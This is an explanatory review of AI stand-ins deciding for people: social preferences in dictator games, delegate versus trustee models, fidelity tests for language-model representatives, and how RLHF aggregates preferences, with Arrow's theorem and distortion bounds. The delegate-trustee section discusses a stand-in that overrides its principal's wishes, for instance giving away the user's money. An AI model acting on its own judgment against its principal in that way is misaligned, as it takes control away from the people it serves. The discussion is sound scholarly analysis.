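# AI systems that decide on people's behalf, and whether they reflect human social preferences

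## What it means for an AI to decide on behalf of people

Some AI systems make choices in place of a person or a group. They approve card payments, help to plan work schedules and recommend bail decisions to courts. Researchers now study whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could vote on policies for the people they serve. Such a system is a *stand-in*, and the person or group it decides for is its *principal*. Many of these choices also affect other people, and the stand-in then needs some idea of how much its principal cares about them.

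Suppose an AI has to divide money between its user and a stranger. It can pay the user €7.60 and the stranger €4.90, or the user €4.40 and the stranger €7.10. If its only information is that the user likes money, it will choose the first option. That is the right choice for some users, but others would give up the €3.20 so that the stranger got more. If the user instead gets €8.70 either way and the stranger gets €1.40 or €5.20, the user's wish for money is no help in choosing. The right choice then depends entirely on whether he wants the stranger to have more, wants them to have less, or doesn't care.

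Both pairs of amounts come from Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*. The three economists had people make a series of such decisions, then let an algorithm make one more for them. They argue that an AI that decides for an individual or a society has to learn that individual's or society's preferences, including their social preferences.

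### Social preferences and the dictator game

A person's *social preferences* are the weight they give to other people's outcomes. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, define the term using a utility function, which is a formula for how good an outcome is in someone's eyes. You have social preferences if the formula includes at least one other person's payoff, and you are purely self-interested if it includes only your own. The definition covers spite as well as kindness, so somebody who pays to make a rival poorer has social preferences, as does somebody who gives to charity.

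Economists measure these preferences with the *dictator game*, an experiment in which one person (the dictator) decides how to split money with another, who has no say. In the related ultimatum game, the receiver can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing, so a generous offer may come from fear of rejection. The dictator game removes that motive. Experimenters usually also keep the players anonymous and have them meet only once, so the dictator cannot expect a returned favour or a better reputation. Fehr and Charness grant that this strips out much of what shapes real social relations. The game therefore isolates a person's regard for a stranger, and an AI that deals with its user's colleagues or neighbours on the user's behalf would need to take account of more than that.

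Klockmann and colleagues use a small version of the game, in which the dictator chooses between two fixed allocations of points each time, with 100 points worth €1. The dictator and receiver first do the same dull task, searching for strings of digits in a grid of zeros and ones, and earn the same number of points, so neither has a better claim to the money. The *selfish option* is the one that pays the dictator at least as much as the alternative. The label can be slightly misleading, because in some pairs the selfish option is better for both players. In one such pair, the selfish option gives the dictator 930 points and the receiver 510, while the alternative gives them 810 and 150.

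### A formula for the weight on others

To compare one person with another, or a person with a stand-in, it helps to put numbers on this regard for others. Klockmann and colleagues take their formula from Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, who built it on earlier models of fairness:

u = (1 − αs − βr) · own payoff + (αs + βr) · other's payoff

Here s and r are switches. When the dictator is behind, meaning that she ends up with less than the other person, s = 1 and r = 0. When she is ahead, r = 1 and s = 0. Only one switch can be on at a time, so the formula boils down to a weighted sum of the two payoffs. The weight on the other person is α when the dictator is behind and β when she is ahead. (If the two payoffs are equal, both switches are off and u is just her own payoff.)

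A weight of zero means the other person's payoff makes no difference to her. With a positive weight, she values the other person's gain and will pay for it if the price is low enough. With a negative weight, the other person's gain bothers her, and she may give up some of her own money to reduce it.

A weight of 0.5 means she values a point for the other person as much as a point for herself. Bruhin and colleagues explain this with a one-for-one trade. The other person's extra point raises her utility by α, and giving up her own point lowers it by 1 − α, so the trade is worth making only if α is larger than 1 − α, or above 0.5. The same reasoning applies to β and to other exchange rates. If she must give up c points to give the other person g points, and the choice does not change who is ahead, she does it when her weight is above c/(c + g).

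There are two weights because a person may feel differently about someone richer than about someone poorer. A dictator with a negative α and a positive β dislikes inequality in both directions, so she resents being behind and is willing to share when ahead. If both weights are positive she is altruistic, and if both are negative she is spiteful. Bruhin and colleagues did not expect to find anyone with a positive α and a negative β, who would be generous to richer people and grudging to poorer people.

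The table applies the formula to five of the decisions in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment. Each pair of numbers gives the dictator's points, then the receiver's.

| Selfish option | Alternative | Dictator's position | Who prefers the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 890 / 140 | 850 / 520 | ahead in both | anyone with β above 0.10 |
| 1,050 / 270 | 690 / 390 | ahead in both | anyone with β above 0.75 |
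| 350 / 680 | 310 / 1,060 | behind in both | anyone with α above 0.10 |
| 390 / 1,050 | 270 / 690 | behind in both | anyone with α below −0.5 |
| 760 / 490 | 440 / 710 | ahead, then behind | anyone whose α and β add up to more than 1.19 |

In the fourth row, the dictator gives up 120 points to take 360 away from someone who has more than she does, which is attractive only if α is fairly strongly negative. The last row is the stand-in's problem from the opening example. If the dictator chooses the generous option there, she gives up 320 points, the other person gains only 220, and she ends up with less than the other person. A user would want that option only if they had a high regard for strangers.

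People are not perfectly consistent, so both research teams treat each choice as partly random. The larger the gap in u between two options, the more likely the dictator is to choose the better one. Another parameter, σ, sets how strongly the gap affects her choice. At σ = 0 she is equally likely to choose either option, and at very high values she nearly always chooses the one with the higher u. When a person is close to indifferent, there may be no single answer for a stand-in to copy.

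The formula also covers only who gets how much. Bruhin and colleagues add one term for repaying kindness and another for repaying unkindness, and Fehr and Charness review research on merit, luck, guilt and the wish to look good. α and β alone can't describe a principal who would happily share with a stranger but not with someone who had cheated him.

### One person's preferences and a group's decision

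"Reflecting human preferences" covers two different tasks. An AI may have to copy one person's regard for others, which means getting that person's α and β, or similar parameters, right. Or it may have to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and copying each person accurately does not determine how to do that.

For example, suppose three people share a stand-in that must pick either 890 / 140 or 850 / 520, the options in the first row of the table, for all of them. Two of them have a β of 0.05 and the third has a β of 0.9, and the stand-in has all three numbers exactly right. If it takes a majority vote, the selfish option wins by two to one. If it averages the three weights, it gets about 0.33, which is well above the threshold of 0.10, so it picks the alternative. The results differ, even though the stand-in is right about everyone in both cases, because a majority vote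 counts only which option each person prefers, while averaging also counts how strongly they prefer it.

The mathematical name for what the three people need is a *social choice function*. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define it as a mapping

h: Θ → Ω

where Ω is the set of possible outcomes and Θ is the set of all possible combinations of the participants' "types". A type is whatever describes one participant's preferences over the outcomes. Feed in one type per person and the function returns one outcome.

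An *aggregation rule* is a procedure for turning individual votes into a group decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives its simplest examples for two alternatives, with each vote recorded as 1 or −1. Majority rule adds up the votes and takes the sign of the total. Weighted majority rule first multiplies each vote by a number, so that some people count for more. Under a dictatorship, the group's decision is always the vote of one fixed person. (This is unrelated to the dictator game, where the word only means that one player makes the split.) With three voters, two alternatives and ties allowed, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules, so an instruction to "reflect the group" does not specify which one to use.

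People's preferences can also be combined at different stages. Jarrett and colleagues give each participant their own stand-in, and the stand-ins take part in a group process that produces the outcome. A developer could instead train a single stand-in on everybody's data. The training procedure would then combine the preferences, possibly without anyone having deliberately chosen a rule for doing so.

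### Where a stand-in gets its preferences

A stand-in can learn its preferences from *observed choices*. In Klockmann and colleagues' basic design, a dictator makes 30 decisions and an algorithm then makes the 31st, with real money at stake for both players. The algorithm is a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Its inputs are the payoffs in the chosen and rejected options, along with their sums and differences. It finds patterns in the choices and extends them to a new case, without estimating α or β, which the researchers use to describe the dictators. Jarrett and colleagues use a different kind of behaviour, training language models on opinions and criticisms that individual participants have written.

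*Written instructions* are quicker to give, but they leave gaps. If a user tells a stand-in to "be fair", it could have trouble choosing between 1,050 / 270 and 690 / 390, the options in the second row of the table. It should choose 690 / 390 if fairness means a smaller gap between the two people, but 1,050 / 270 if fairness means the largest combined total (1,320 points against 1,080). In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) connect this with the older problem in designing autonomous systems of when to follow a user's explicit instructions and when to follow the broader intent behind them.

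A developer can also give a language model a *description of the person* and ask what someone like that would choose. For their experiment, Fulay and colleagues had a model write biographies of a hundred invented Americans, starting from features such as income and political affiliation. Such a description gives a good deal of information about the groups a person belongs to, but perhaps very little about how they treat strangers.

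Finally, a language model already has tendencies from its *developer's training* before it gets any information about a principal. Fulay and colleagues look for these by asking a model to vote on a policy without a voter profile. The choices a model makes under such conditions are its *default values*. They can matter even when the model has instructions or a profile, because it still has to answer when these don't settle the question, and it may well fall back on its defaults.

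### Delegates and trustees

If a stand-in has a good estimate of what its principal would choose, should it choose that? Political theorists have long asked the same question about elected representatives. A *delegate* does what the principal would do, while a *trustee* does what it judges best for the principal, even if the principal would have chosen differently.

Edmund Burke made the best-known case for the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* on 3 November 1774. A colleague had spoken in favour of letting voters give their member of parliament binding instructions. Burke replied that a representative owes his voters hard work, close contact and great respect for their opinions, and should put their interests before his own. But Burke said the representative also owes them his own judgment, and "betrays, instead of serving" them if he gives it up to follow their opinion.

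Burke defended this by arguing that lawmaking is a matter of reason and judgment, so it makes no sense to fix the conclusion before the discussion, or to let people three hundred miles from where the arguments are heard fix it. He added that parliament serves one nation with one common interest, so if Bristol wanted something plainly opposed to the good of everyone else, its own member should not help bring it about.

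Burke conceded that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will should come before the representative's. Whether a stand-in should act as a delegate or a trustee therefore depends heavily on the kind of question it faces. How much of their own money a user wants a stranger to have seems to be a matter of will, so even Burke's argument favours a delegate there. A vote on carbon emissions depends partly on facts that the principal may have wrong, so a trustee has more to contribute. Many decisions involve both will and judgment, and people disagree about how much of each. For example, someone who thinks there are right answers about what we owe to strangers will treat some questions as matters of judgment that others consider matters of taste.

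Delegates and trustees also need different tests. The test for a delegate is whether it chose what the principal would have chosen, and a researcher can often find that out by asking the principal to choose. Fulay and colleagues have their delegate predict a person's vote, while their trustee estimates how well each result would serve that person over time and votes for the better one. Because the trustee may depart from the person's own vote on purpose, comparing the two votes cannot show whether it succeeded. Judging a trustee requires an independent standard of what is good for the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, theorists disagree about whether such a standard exists. Some identify people's best interests with the preferences they express, and others appeal to something objective. Burke belongs to the second group as Pitkin (1967)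 reads him in *The Concept of Representation*, because he treats interests as real things that exist apart from anyone's opinion of them.

Unlike the trustee in Fulay and colleagues' experiment, Burke's trustee is responsible for the good of the whole nation as well as that of his own voters. In the earlier example, the user would keep €7.60 and leave the stranger €4.90, so a delegate should do the same. A trustee for the user alone would probably agree, unless it had reason to think generosity would serve him better in the long run. A trustee on Burke's model would have to consider the stranger's interests too, and could end up giving away the user's money against his wishes.

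## Theory: when a stand-in counts as faithful to its principal

Suppose a residents' association is writing a joint statement about a new road, and one member sends a stand-in. The stand-in makes the points she would have made but leaves out her jokes. It behaves differently than she would have, but the statement is exactly the same as if she had attended.

*Individual fidelity* is how often a stand-in chooses what its principal would have chosen. *Collective fidelity* is how closely the outcome that stand-ins produce matches what the people themselves would have produced. Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind formalize how the two are related and argue that a good representative is one that preserves the outcome.

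### Three tests of equivalence

Jarrett and colleagues describe a group decision as a series of steps. In their main example, three to five people each write an opinion on a political question, a language model drafts a joint statement, the participants write critiques, and the model revises the draft. At each step, x is the situation the participants face and u is what they write in response. Their behaviour, π*, gives the probability of each response in each situation. The *mechanism*, τ, turns the situation and the responses into the next situation. If stand-ins replace some or all of the participants, the group's behaviour changes from π* to π.

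The *behaviour test* requires the two to be identical in every situation:

π(u | x) = π*(u | x) for all x and u

A stand-in that passes is a clone of its principal, jokes included.

The *step test* requires the same effect at each step of the procedure. Let Q be a function that gives a score to a situation and the responses to it. Starting from x and u, the mechanism produces a new situation x′ and the participants respond with u′. The Bellman operator, B(π, τ), turns Q into the expected value of Q(x′, u′), which is the score one step ahead. The stand-ins pass if

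B(π, τ) Q = B(π*, τ) Q for all τ in 𝒯 and all Q in 𝒬

where 𝒯 is a set of mechanisms and 𝒬 is a set of scoring functions.

The *outcome test* applies the operator once for each of the T steps, so it compares only the expected payoffs at the end:

B(π, τ)ᵀ Q = B(π*, τ)ᵀ Q for all τ in 𝒯 and all Q in 𝒬

Here Q scores the final outcome, for example by how much each participant values it. Because the comparison covers every participant, a stand-in fails if it makes a neighbour worse off, even if its own principal's payoff is unchanged.

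The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and often builds a model of its environment. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued that such a model should use its limited capacity for what matters to planning. They treat two models that give the same Bellman updates as equivalent. Jarrett and colleagues apply this idea to people's behaviour instead of environments.

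### Why copying is both too strict and too weak

The behaviour test is too strict because some of what people write makes no difference. If jokes don't affect the statement that the model drafts, a stand-in can drop them without affecting anyone. The step test isn't necessarily more lenient, because a scoring function can count anything, including jokes. Jarrett and colleagues prove that if 𝒯 contains every possible mechanism and 𝒬 every possible scoring function, only clones pass the step test. Under the outcome test, a stand-in can vary any part of its response that never affects the expected payoffs.

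Copying is also too weak a test, they argue, because small errors can build up. An early slip changes the situation everyone responds to next. Even if errors are independent, a stand-in that matches its principal 95% of the time at each of ten steps has about a 60% chance of matching her at all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A developer who checks only single responses could be too optimistic about the final result.

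This second objection applies only to imperfect copies. Jarrett and colleagues prove, under a technical condition on 𝒬, that anything that passes the behaviour test passes the step test, and anything that passes the step test passes the outcome test. A perfect copy therefore passes all three. But real stand-ins are imperfect, so it matters which errors each test counts. Under the outcome test, an error counts only if it changes what somebody can expect to get.

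### What the outcome test leaves open

A stand-in can be faithful under one mechanism but not under another. In the earlier example of three people with β values of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, suppose the third person's stand-in puts his β at 0.15. A majority vote still goes against him. But if the group averages the three weights, the error lowers the average from 0.33 to 0.08, which is below the threshold of 0.10, so the decision flips to the selfish option. Jarrett and colleagues deal with this by measuring the largest gap in expected payoffs across all the mechanisms in 𝒯. To use this measure, a developer has to know in advance what kinds of procedure the stand-in will be used in.

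The outcome test also depends on what the other participants do. Suppose a proposal would pass by 70 votes to 30, but the stand-in for one of the 30 opponents abstains. The proposal still passes, so the stand-in passes the test. The principal might well be dissatisfied, because people may care about being heard as well as about the outcome. She may have wanted her objection on record, or the majority to have to answer it.

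Jarrett and colleagues' framework could accommodate part of this. They allow the situation x to include the history of the procedure, so the final outcome could include a record of who said what, and the principal could value that record. The abstaining stand-in would then fail. But the more of the procedure the outcome includes, the less freedom the stand-in has, until the outcome test hardly differs from the behaviour test. And if the principal values taking part in person, none of the tests can detect the loss, since a perfect clone leaves the same record as she would.

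People outside the group have no payoffs of their own in this account. If a committee's stand-ins divide money between the committee and a stranger, the stranger's share counts only to the extent that the members care about it.

The outcome test is also difficult to apply in practice because it requires knowing how much each person values each outcome. Jarrett and colleagues concede that human endorsement is the most solid basis for judging a representative, but in their experiment they used a separate language model to estimate the payoffs. They present their stand-ins as a tool for simulating group decisions and do not advocate using them to replace human accountability.

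### How much to tell a stand-in

A stand-in can pass these tests only if it has enough information about its principal, and providing that information takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each decide how much to reveal. Before a stand-in learns anything about its principal, it has a *prior*, which is a guess about what people in general prefer. The preference it expresses is, on average,

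λ · true preference + (1 − λ) · prior

λ ranges from 0, when the principal reveals nothing and the stand-in expresses the prior, to 1, when she reveals everything and the stand-in expresses her exact preference. Each further bit of information raises λ by less and takes more effort to reveal. Revealing everything would take infinite effort, so nobody does. The joint decision is the average of what the two stand-ins express.

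For example, suppose Alice and Bob have to decide what percentage of a shared fund to give to charity. Alice wants 80, Bob wants 30, and the prior is 50. If they took part directly and averaged their preferences, they would give 55. With λ = 0.5 for both, Alice's stand-in asks for 65 and Bob's asks for 40, so the decision is 52.5. The stand-ins are off by 15 and 10 points, but in opposite directions, so most of the error cancels out.

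If Bob wants 70 instead, both errors go in the same direction. The stand-ins ask for 65 and 60, and the decision is 62.5, which is lower than either person wanted. Direct participation would have given 75. In general, if dA and dB are how far Alice and Bob are above the prior (negative if they are below it), the decision is off by

|(1 − λA) · dA + (1 − λB) · dB| / 2

Chen and colleagues call two people's preferences *conflicting* if they are on opposite sides of the prior and *aligned* if they are on the same side, regardless of how far apart they are. With a prior of 50, people who want 49 and 51 have conflicting preferences, while people who want 55 and 95 have aligned ones.

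### Competing and free-riding

The two values of λ don't have to be equal, because each person chooses how much to reveal in light of what the other reveals. In the model, each person wants to minimise the squared distance between the decision and their own preference, plus the cost of revealing. An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither person could do better by changing only their own.

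When Alice's and Bob's preferences conflict, the more Bob's stand-in pulls the decision down, the more Alice gains by giving her own stand-in better information. When their preferences are aligned, what Alice reveals also moves the decision in Bob's direction, so he can avoid the effort of informing his own stand-in. Chen and colleagues prove that when both people reveal something, they reveal more if their preferences conflict than if their preferences are aligned at the same distances from the prior.

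The table shows the equilibrium for both versions of the example, using the functions from Chen and colleagues' simulations. In those functions, λ is the proportion of information revealed, and revealing it costs −k · ln(1 − λ). The cost parameter k is 300, which suits a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Alice wants 80, Bob wants 30 | Alice wants 80, Bob wants 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision with direct participation | 55 | 75 |
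| Alice's λ | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Bob's λ | 0.40 | 0 |
| What the stand-ins ask for | 68 and 42 | 66.3 and 50 |
| Decision with stand-ins | 55 | 58.1 |

Bob is 20 points from the prior in both cases, but he reveals a good deal in one and nothing in the other. In the aligned case, he would choose a λ of about 0.18 if Alice revealed nothing. Because she reveals quite a lot, he reveals nothing, and the resulting decision is far too low for both of them.

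In the conflicting case, the decision is the same as if the principals had participated directly, even though neither stand-in requests what its principal wants. The stand-ins therefore fail the behaviour test but pass the outcome test for this mechanism. They would fail the outcome test if the mechanism let one of them, picked at random, decide alone. The exact match also depends on the cost function. With this one, it holds for any k below 500, the value at which Bob stops revealing anything.

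### Who gains and who loses

Chen and colleagues prove that the total preference loss, the sum of the two squared distances, is never smaller with stand-ins than with direct participation. This follows almost directly from their model, in which direct participation produces the average. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so no other procedure could do better by this measure.

A person close to the prior can still gain, because the other stand-in's errors move the decision towards the prior. In the example with λ = 0.5, the decision moves from 55 to 52.5. Bob's distance from it falls from 25 points to 22.5, while Alice's rises to 27.5, and the total loss rises from 1,250 to 1,262.5. In a more extreme case, Bob wants 55 and Alice wants 80. The equilibrium decision is about 58, much better for Bob than the 67.5 they would reach directly, and he doesn't have to reveal anything.

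Direct participation also takes time, and if it takes enough, stand-ins are better overall. For the two pairs in the table, the burden of taking part would have to exceed about 214 per person in the conflicting case and 402 in the aligned case, in the same units as the squared distances. So stand-ins are harder to justify for the pair who want nearly the same thing.

These results come from a model with two people, one dimension of preference and a simple average. Both people have the same prior, the same cost of revealing and the same relationship between information and λ. Chen and colleagues expect their main insights to survive if people differ in cost or skill, but they leave other aggregation rules to later work. A committee with ten members and several issues could behave quite differently.

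The model also lets people withhold information but not lie, with or without stand-ins. If Alice and Bob took part directly and could exaggerate, Alice would say 100 and Bob would say 0. They would then give 50, for a total loss of 1,300, which is more than the 1,262.5 from the stand-ins with λ = 0.5. The claim that stand-ins never beat direct participation on preference loss therefore assumes that people don't lie when they speak for themselves.

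### One model with many users

Chen and colleagues base their stand-ins on a model of a single user by Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*. The user sends the AI a message about what she wants, and the message is noisier if she puts in less effort. The AI combines it with what it knows about the population, and its output is

V/(V + N) · message + N/(V + N) · population average

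λ corresponds to V/(V + N), where V is the variance of preferences across the population and N is the variance of the noise. Pulling the output towards the average minimises the expected squared error given what the AI knows, so it is not a malfunction. Castro and colleagues deliberately assume that the AI knows the population perfectly and that users understand the AI. The problems they find still arise, because people rationally limit their effort.

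Each user can also do the task herself, which takes a fixed amount of effort. Castro and colleagues show that users then fall into as many as three groups. Those with common preferences say nothing and accept the default output, those with less common preferences put in effort to explain what they want, and the most unusual users work alone. Users who are only just close enough to the average to accept the default end up with the output furthest from what they wanted.

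The paper is about tasks such as writing abstracts and news articles, but the same reasoning seems to apply to preferences about other people's welfare. Very generous and very selfish users would both get stand-ins closer to the average than they are, unless they took the trouble to explain their preferences or decided for themselves.

If everyone uses the AI, its outputs vary less than people's preferences do. In one of Castro and colleagues' simulations, more than 60% of outputs are exactly the default. How much this matters for a group depends on what the group does with the outputs. Suppose many people let the same model decide what percentage of their bonus to give away, with λ = 0.5 for everyone and a prior equal to the population average of 50%. The average output is still 50%, although most individual outputs are wrong. But if the stand-ins vote on a proposal to give at least 60%,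 a stand-in votes yes only if its principal wants to give 70% or more.

If the prior is biased, the average output is wrong too. With a prior of 40 in the same example, the average falls to 45. Castro and colleagues prove that this shift can't be larger than the bias in the prior. The shift disappears as either communicating with the AI or working without it becomes effortless, and it approaches the full bias as both become prohibitively difficult. A small bias is hard to detect from users' satisfaction because it moves the default closer to nearly half of them and further from the rest, leaving the average user hardly any worse off.

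A model's outputs may become training data for its successor, which then has a narrower prior. Users with unusual preferences have to work harder to get what they want, so some give up, and the next prior is narrower still. Castro and colleagues show that if preferences have a maximum and a minimum, as percentages do, all outputs eventually become identical. The proof assumes that everyone always uses the AI, that communicating never gets easier, and that each model learns only from the previous model's outputs. It also assumes that preferences are symmetric around the average and that no sizeable group has exactly the same preference.

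Letting users work without the AI prevents this collapse, because unusual users eventually do so and their own work goes back into the training data. Fresh human data also helps, but how much depends heavily on whose data it is. In simulations where the variance of preferences is 1, adding data from the most extreme 1% of the population in each round keeps the variance of outputs at 0.57, compared with 0.05 when the data comes from the middle 50%, since the model already produces plenty of what those people want.

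## Theory: how many people's preferences become one decision

Majority voting and averaging can lead to different decisions even when a stand-in represents everyone's preferences correctly, as in the earlier example of three people with different β values. Majority voting can also fail to produce a winner.

For example, Ann, Ben and Cara have to choose between three ways of dividing €100, and each of them cares only about their own share.

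| Division | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €50 | €30 | €20 |
| Y | €20 | €50 | €30 |
| Z | €30 | €20 | €50 |

Ben and Cara prefer Y to X, Ann and Ben prefer X to Z, and Ann and Cara prefer Z to Y. So whichever division their stand-ins choose, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century.

### Arrow's theorem

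The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could do better. It would take everyone's ranking of the options and return a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that he wanted it to meet:

- *Unrestricted domain*: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
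- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of x and y depends on people's preferences between x and y, and not on how they rank anything else.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair of options fails the second condition, as the case of Ann, Ben and Cara shows.

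The theorem covers every possible procedure, so a more capable AI can't get around it by finding a cleverer one. Learning more about each person's ranking doesn't help either, because the theorem already assumes the rankings are known.

Under the theorem, an AI may still be able to serve a group, but its procedure has to give up at least one condition or work in a setting that the theorem doesn't cover. With only two options, as in each of Klockmann and colleagues' dictator games, majority voting meets all the conditions. It can also meet them if people's preferences are *single-peaked*, which means that the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point. Preferences about what percentage of a fund to give to charity could well be single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with such preferences and an odd number of voters, majority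 voting always produces a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. Selfish preferences don't guarantee a ranking, since Ann, Ben and Cara are all selfish and still end up in a cycle.

Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more information than rankings contain, such as how strongly people feel. Arrow left this out because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's utility to another's. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid the impossibility unless those strengths can also be compared between people. An AI that has estimated α and β for every user therefore needs a further assumption, for instance that one unit of u matters as much for Ann as for Ben.

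### One group with two winners

Suppose 100 colleagues have to decide what to do with a shared bonus. They can keep all of it (A), give half to charity (B) or give it all to charity (C). Fifty-one of them rank A over B over C, and the other 49 rank B over C over A.

Majority voting picks A, which beats B by 51 to 49 and beats C by the same margin. The *Borda count* instead gives an option 2 points each time somebody ranks it first, 1 point for second place and 0 for last:

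- A gets 51 × 2 = 102 points.
- B gets 51 × 1 + 49 × 2 = 149 points.
- C gets 49 × 1 = 49 points.

B wins by a wide margin. But if the group drops C and gives 1 point for first place and 0 for second, A wins by 51 to 49. Everybody ranks C below B, yet including C changes the winner, so the Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Which of the two rules is closer to what the group wants depends on how strongly people feel, and the rankings don't show that. The table gives two sets of scores out of 100 that both fit the rankings.

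| | 51 people's scores (A / B / C) | 49 people's scores (A / B / C) | Average (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 100 / 90 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 90 | 51 / 94.9 / 44.1 |
| Case 2 | 100 / 10 / 0 | 90 / 100 / 95 | 95.1 / 54.1 / 46.6 |

If the aim is the highest average, the Borda count is right in the first case and majority voting is right in the second. A method that uses only rankings can't distinguish the two cases, so it must get one of them wrong.

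### What a model learns from pooled comparisons

If each of the 100 colleagues has their own stand-in and the stand-ins decide by majority vote, the decision is A. If a developer instead trains a single model on everybody's choices, the training procedure determines how those choices are combined.

Companies train chatbots on pooled choices in much this way. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to give each response a score that accounts for their choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses with high scores. The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of someone choosing a over b is

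P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

where r(a) and r(b) are the scores. The model has one score per option and no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the resulting scores put the options in the same order as the Borda count. For the 100 colleagues, the single model would choose B.

The scores follow the Borda order, which ranks options by total wins, because of how they are fitted. Apart from a small correction for very large scores, the best fit makes each option's total predicted wins against all its opponents equal its actual total. An option with a higher score always has more predicted wins in total, so it must also have more actual wins. In the example, the best fit gives A a score of 0, B 0.71 and C −0.80.

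| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Three scores can't reproduce all three percentages, so the fit is only approximate. It predicts a large majority for B over A, when a narrow majority actually prefers A to B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give every option any score, with a small penalty on large scores. Real training data doesn't meet these conditions, and the choice of pairs can change which option scores highest. If the data contained more than about 25 times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, A would get the highest score. Whoever chooses the pairs therefore has some control over the result, perhaps without realising it.

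Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled comparisons rank options in the same order as average utility when people's departures from the average are random noise that is independent between options and has the same distribution for every option. This assumption is reasonable for small differences in taste, but it fails when a particular group cares about a particular option. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high school students about college, and most of its users are from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

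Giving more weight to strong preferences would help in that case, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They instead train the reward model to produce a range of scores for each response, where a wide range is a sign of hidden disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful responses were and others how harmless. In one version of the method, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two. A developer could use this method to detect disagreement, but would still have to decide what to do about it.

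### How far the average can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility people can lose from pooled training. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people could get as little as half the best achievable average.

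In their model, each person's utility for an option is between 0 and 1, and people choose at random with probabilities that depend on their own utilities:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ · (u(x) − u(y))))

Like σ in the dictator games, γ sets how reliably people choose the option they prefer. This randomness is helpful, because someone who strongly prefers x will choose it more consistently than someone who barely does. Even so, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

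(γ / 2) · (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

For example, let γ be 5. About 20% of people value option a at 1 and every other option at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and every other option at 0.1. Every comparison between two options then comes out 50–50, because the minority's strong preference for a exactly offsets the majority's weak preference against it. The average utility of a is about 0.20 and that of every other option is about 0.08, but nothing in the data distinguishes a from the rest. With many options, a method that relies on these data would almost certainly miss a.

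The table expresses the bounds as a share of the best possible average. The last column assumes the trained model can choose any option freely.

| γ | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Most that any method can guarantee | What RLHF provably guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 58% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | 4% |

RLHF can do much worse when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do. Suppose γ is 10 and one person in a thousand values option b at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Option b wins about 0.10% of its comparisons with c, and a wins about 0.06%. If nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c, b gets a higher score than a. If the original model also hardly ever produces c, the trained model has to choose mostly between a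 and b. RLHF then favours b, although its average utility is about a hundredth of a's. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with γ. Their construction needs a large mismatch between the options people compare and the options the model tends to produce, and they leave open how bad RLHF can be without one.

*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this problem. It looks for a response, or a random mixture of responses, that no permitted alternative would beat in a majority of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion equals the lower bound, even when the model has to stay close to the original, so no method can guarantee less. In the example of the 100 colleagues, it picks A.

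These are worst cases, and results on ordinary data may be much better. The lower bound also matters less if each person answers many questions and the developer records who gave each answer. Gölz and colleagues note that, with enough repeated choices from one person, a Bradley–Terry model recovers that person's utilities up to a constant. This is a reason to have one stand-in per person. But their model gives everyone the same γ and the same scale from 0 to 1, which assumes away Sen's comparability problem. In practice, a decisive person with mild preferences could make the same choices as a hesitant person with strong ones.

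### Letting models of voters vote

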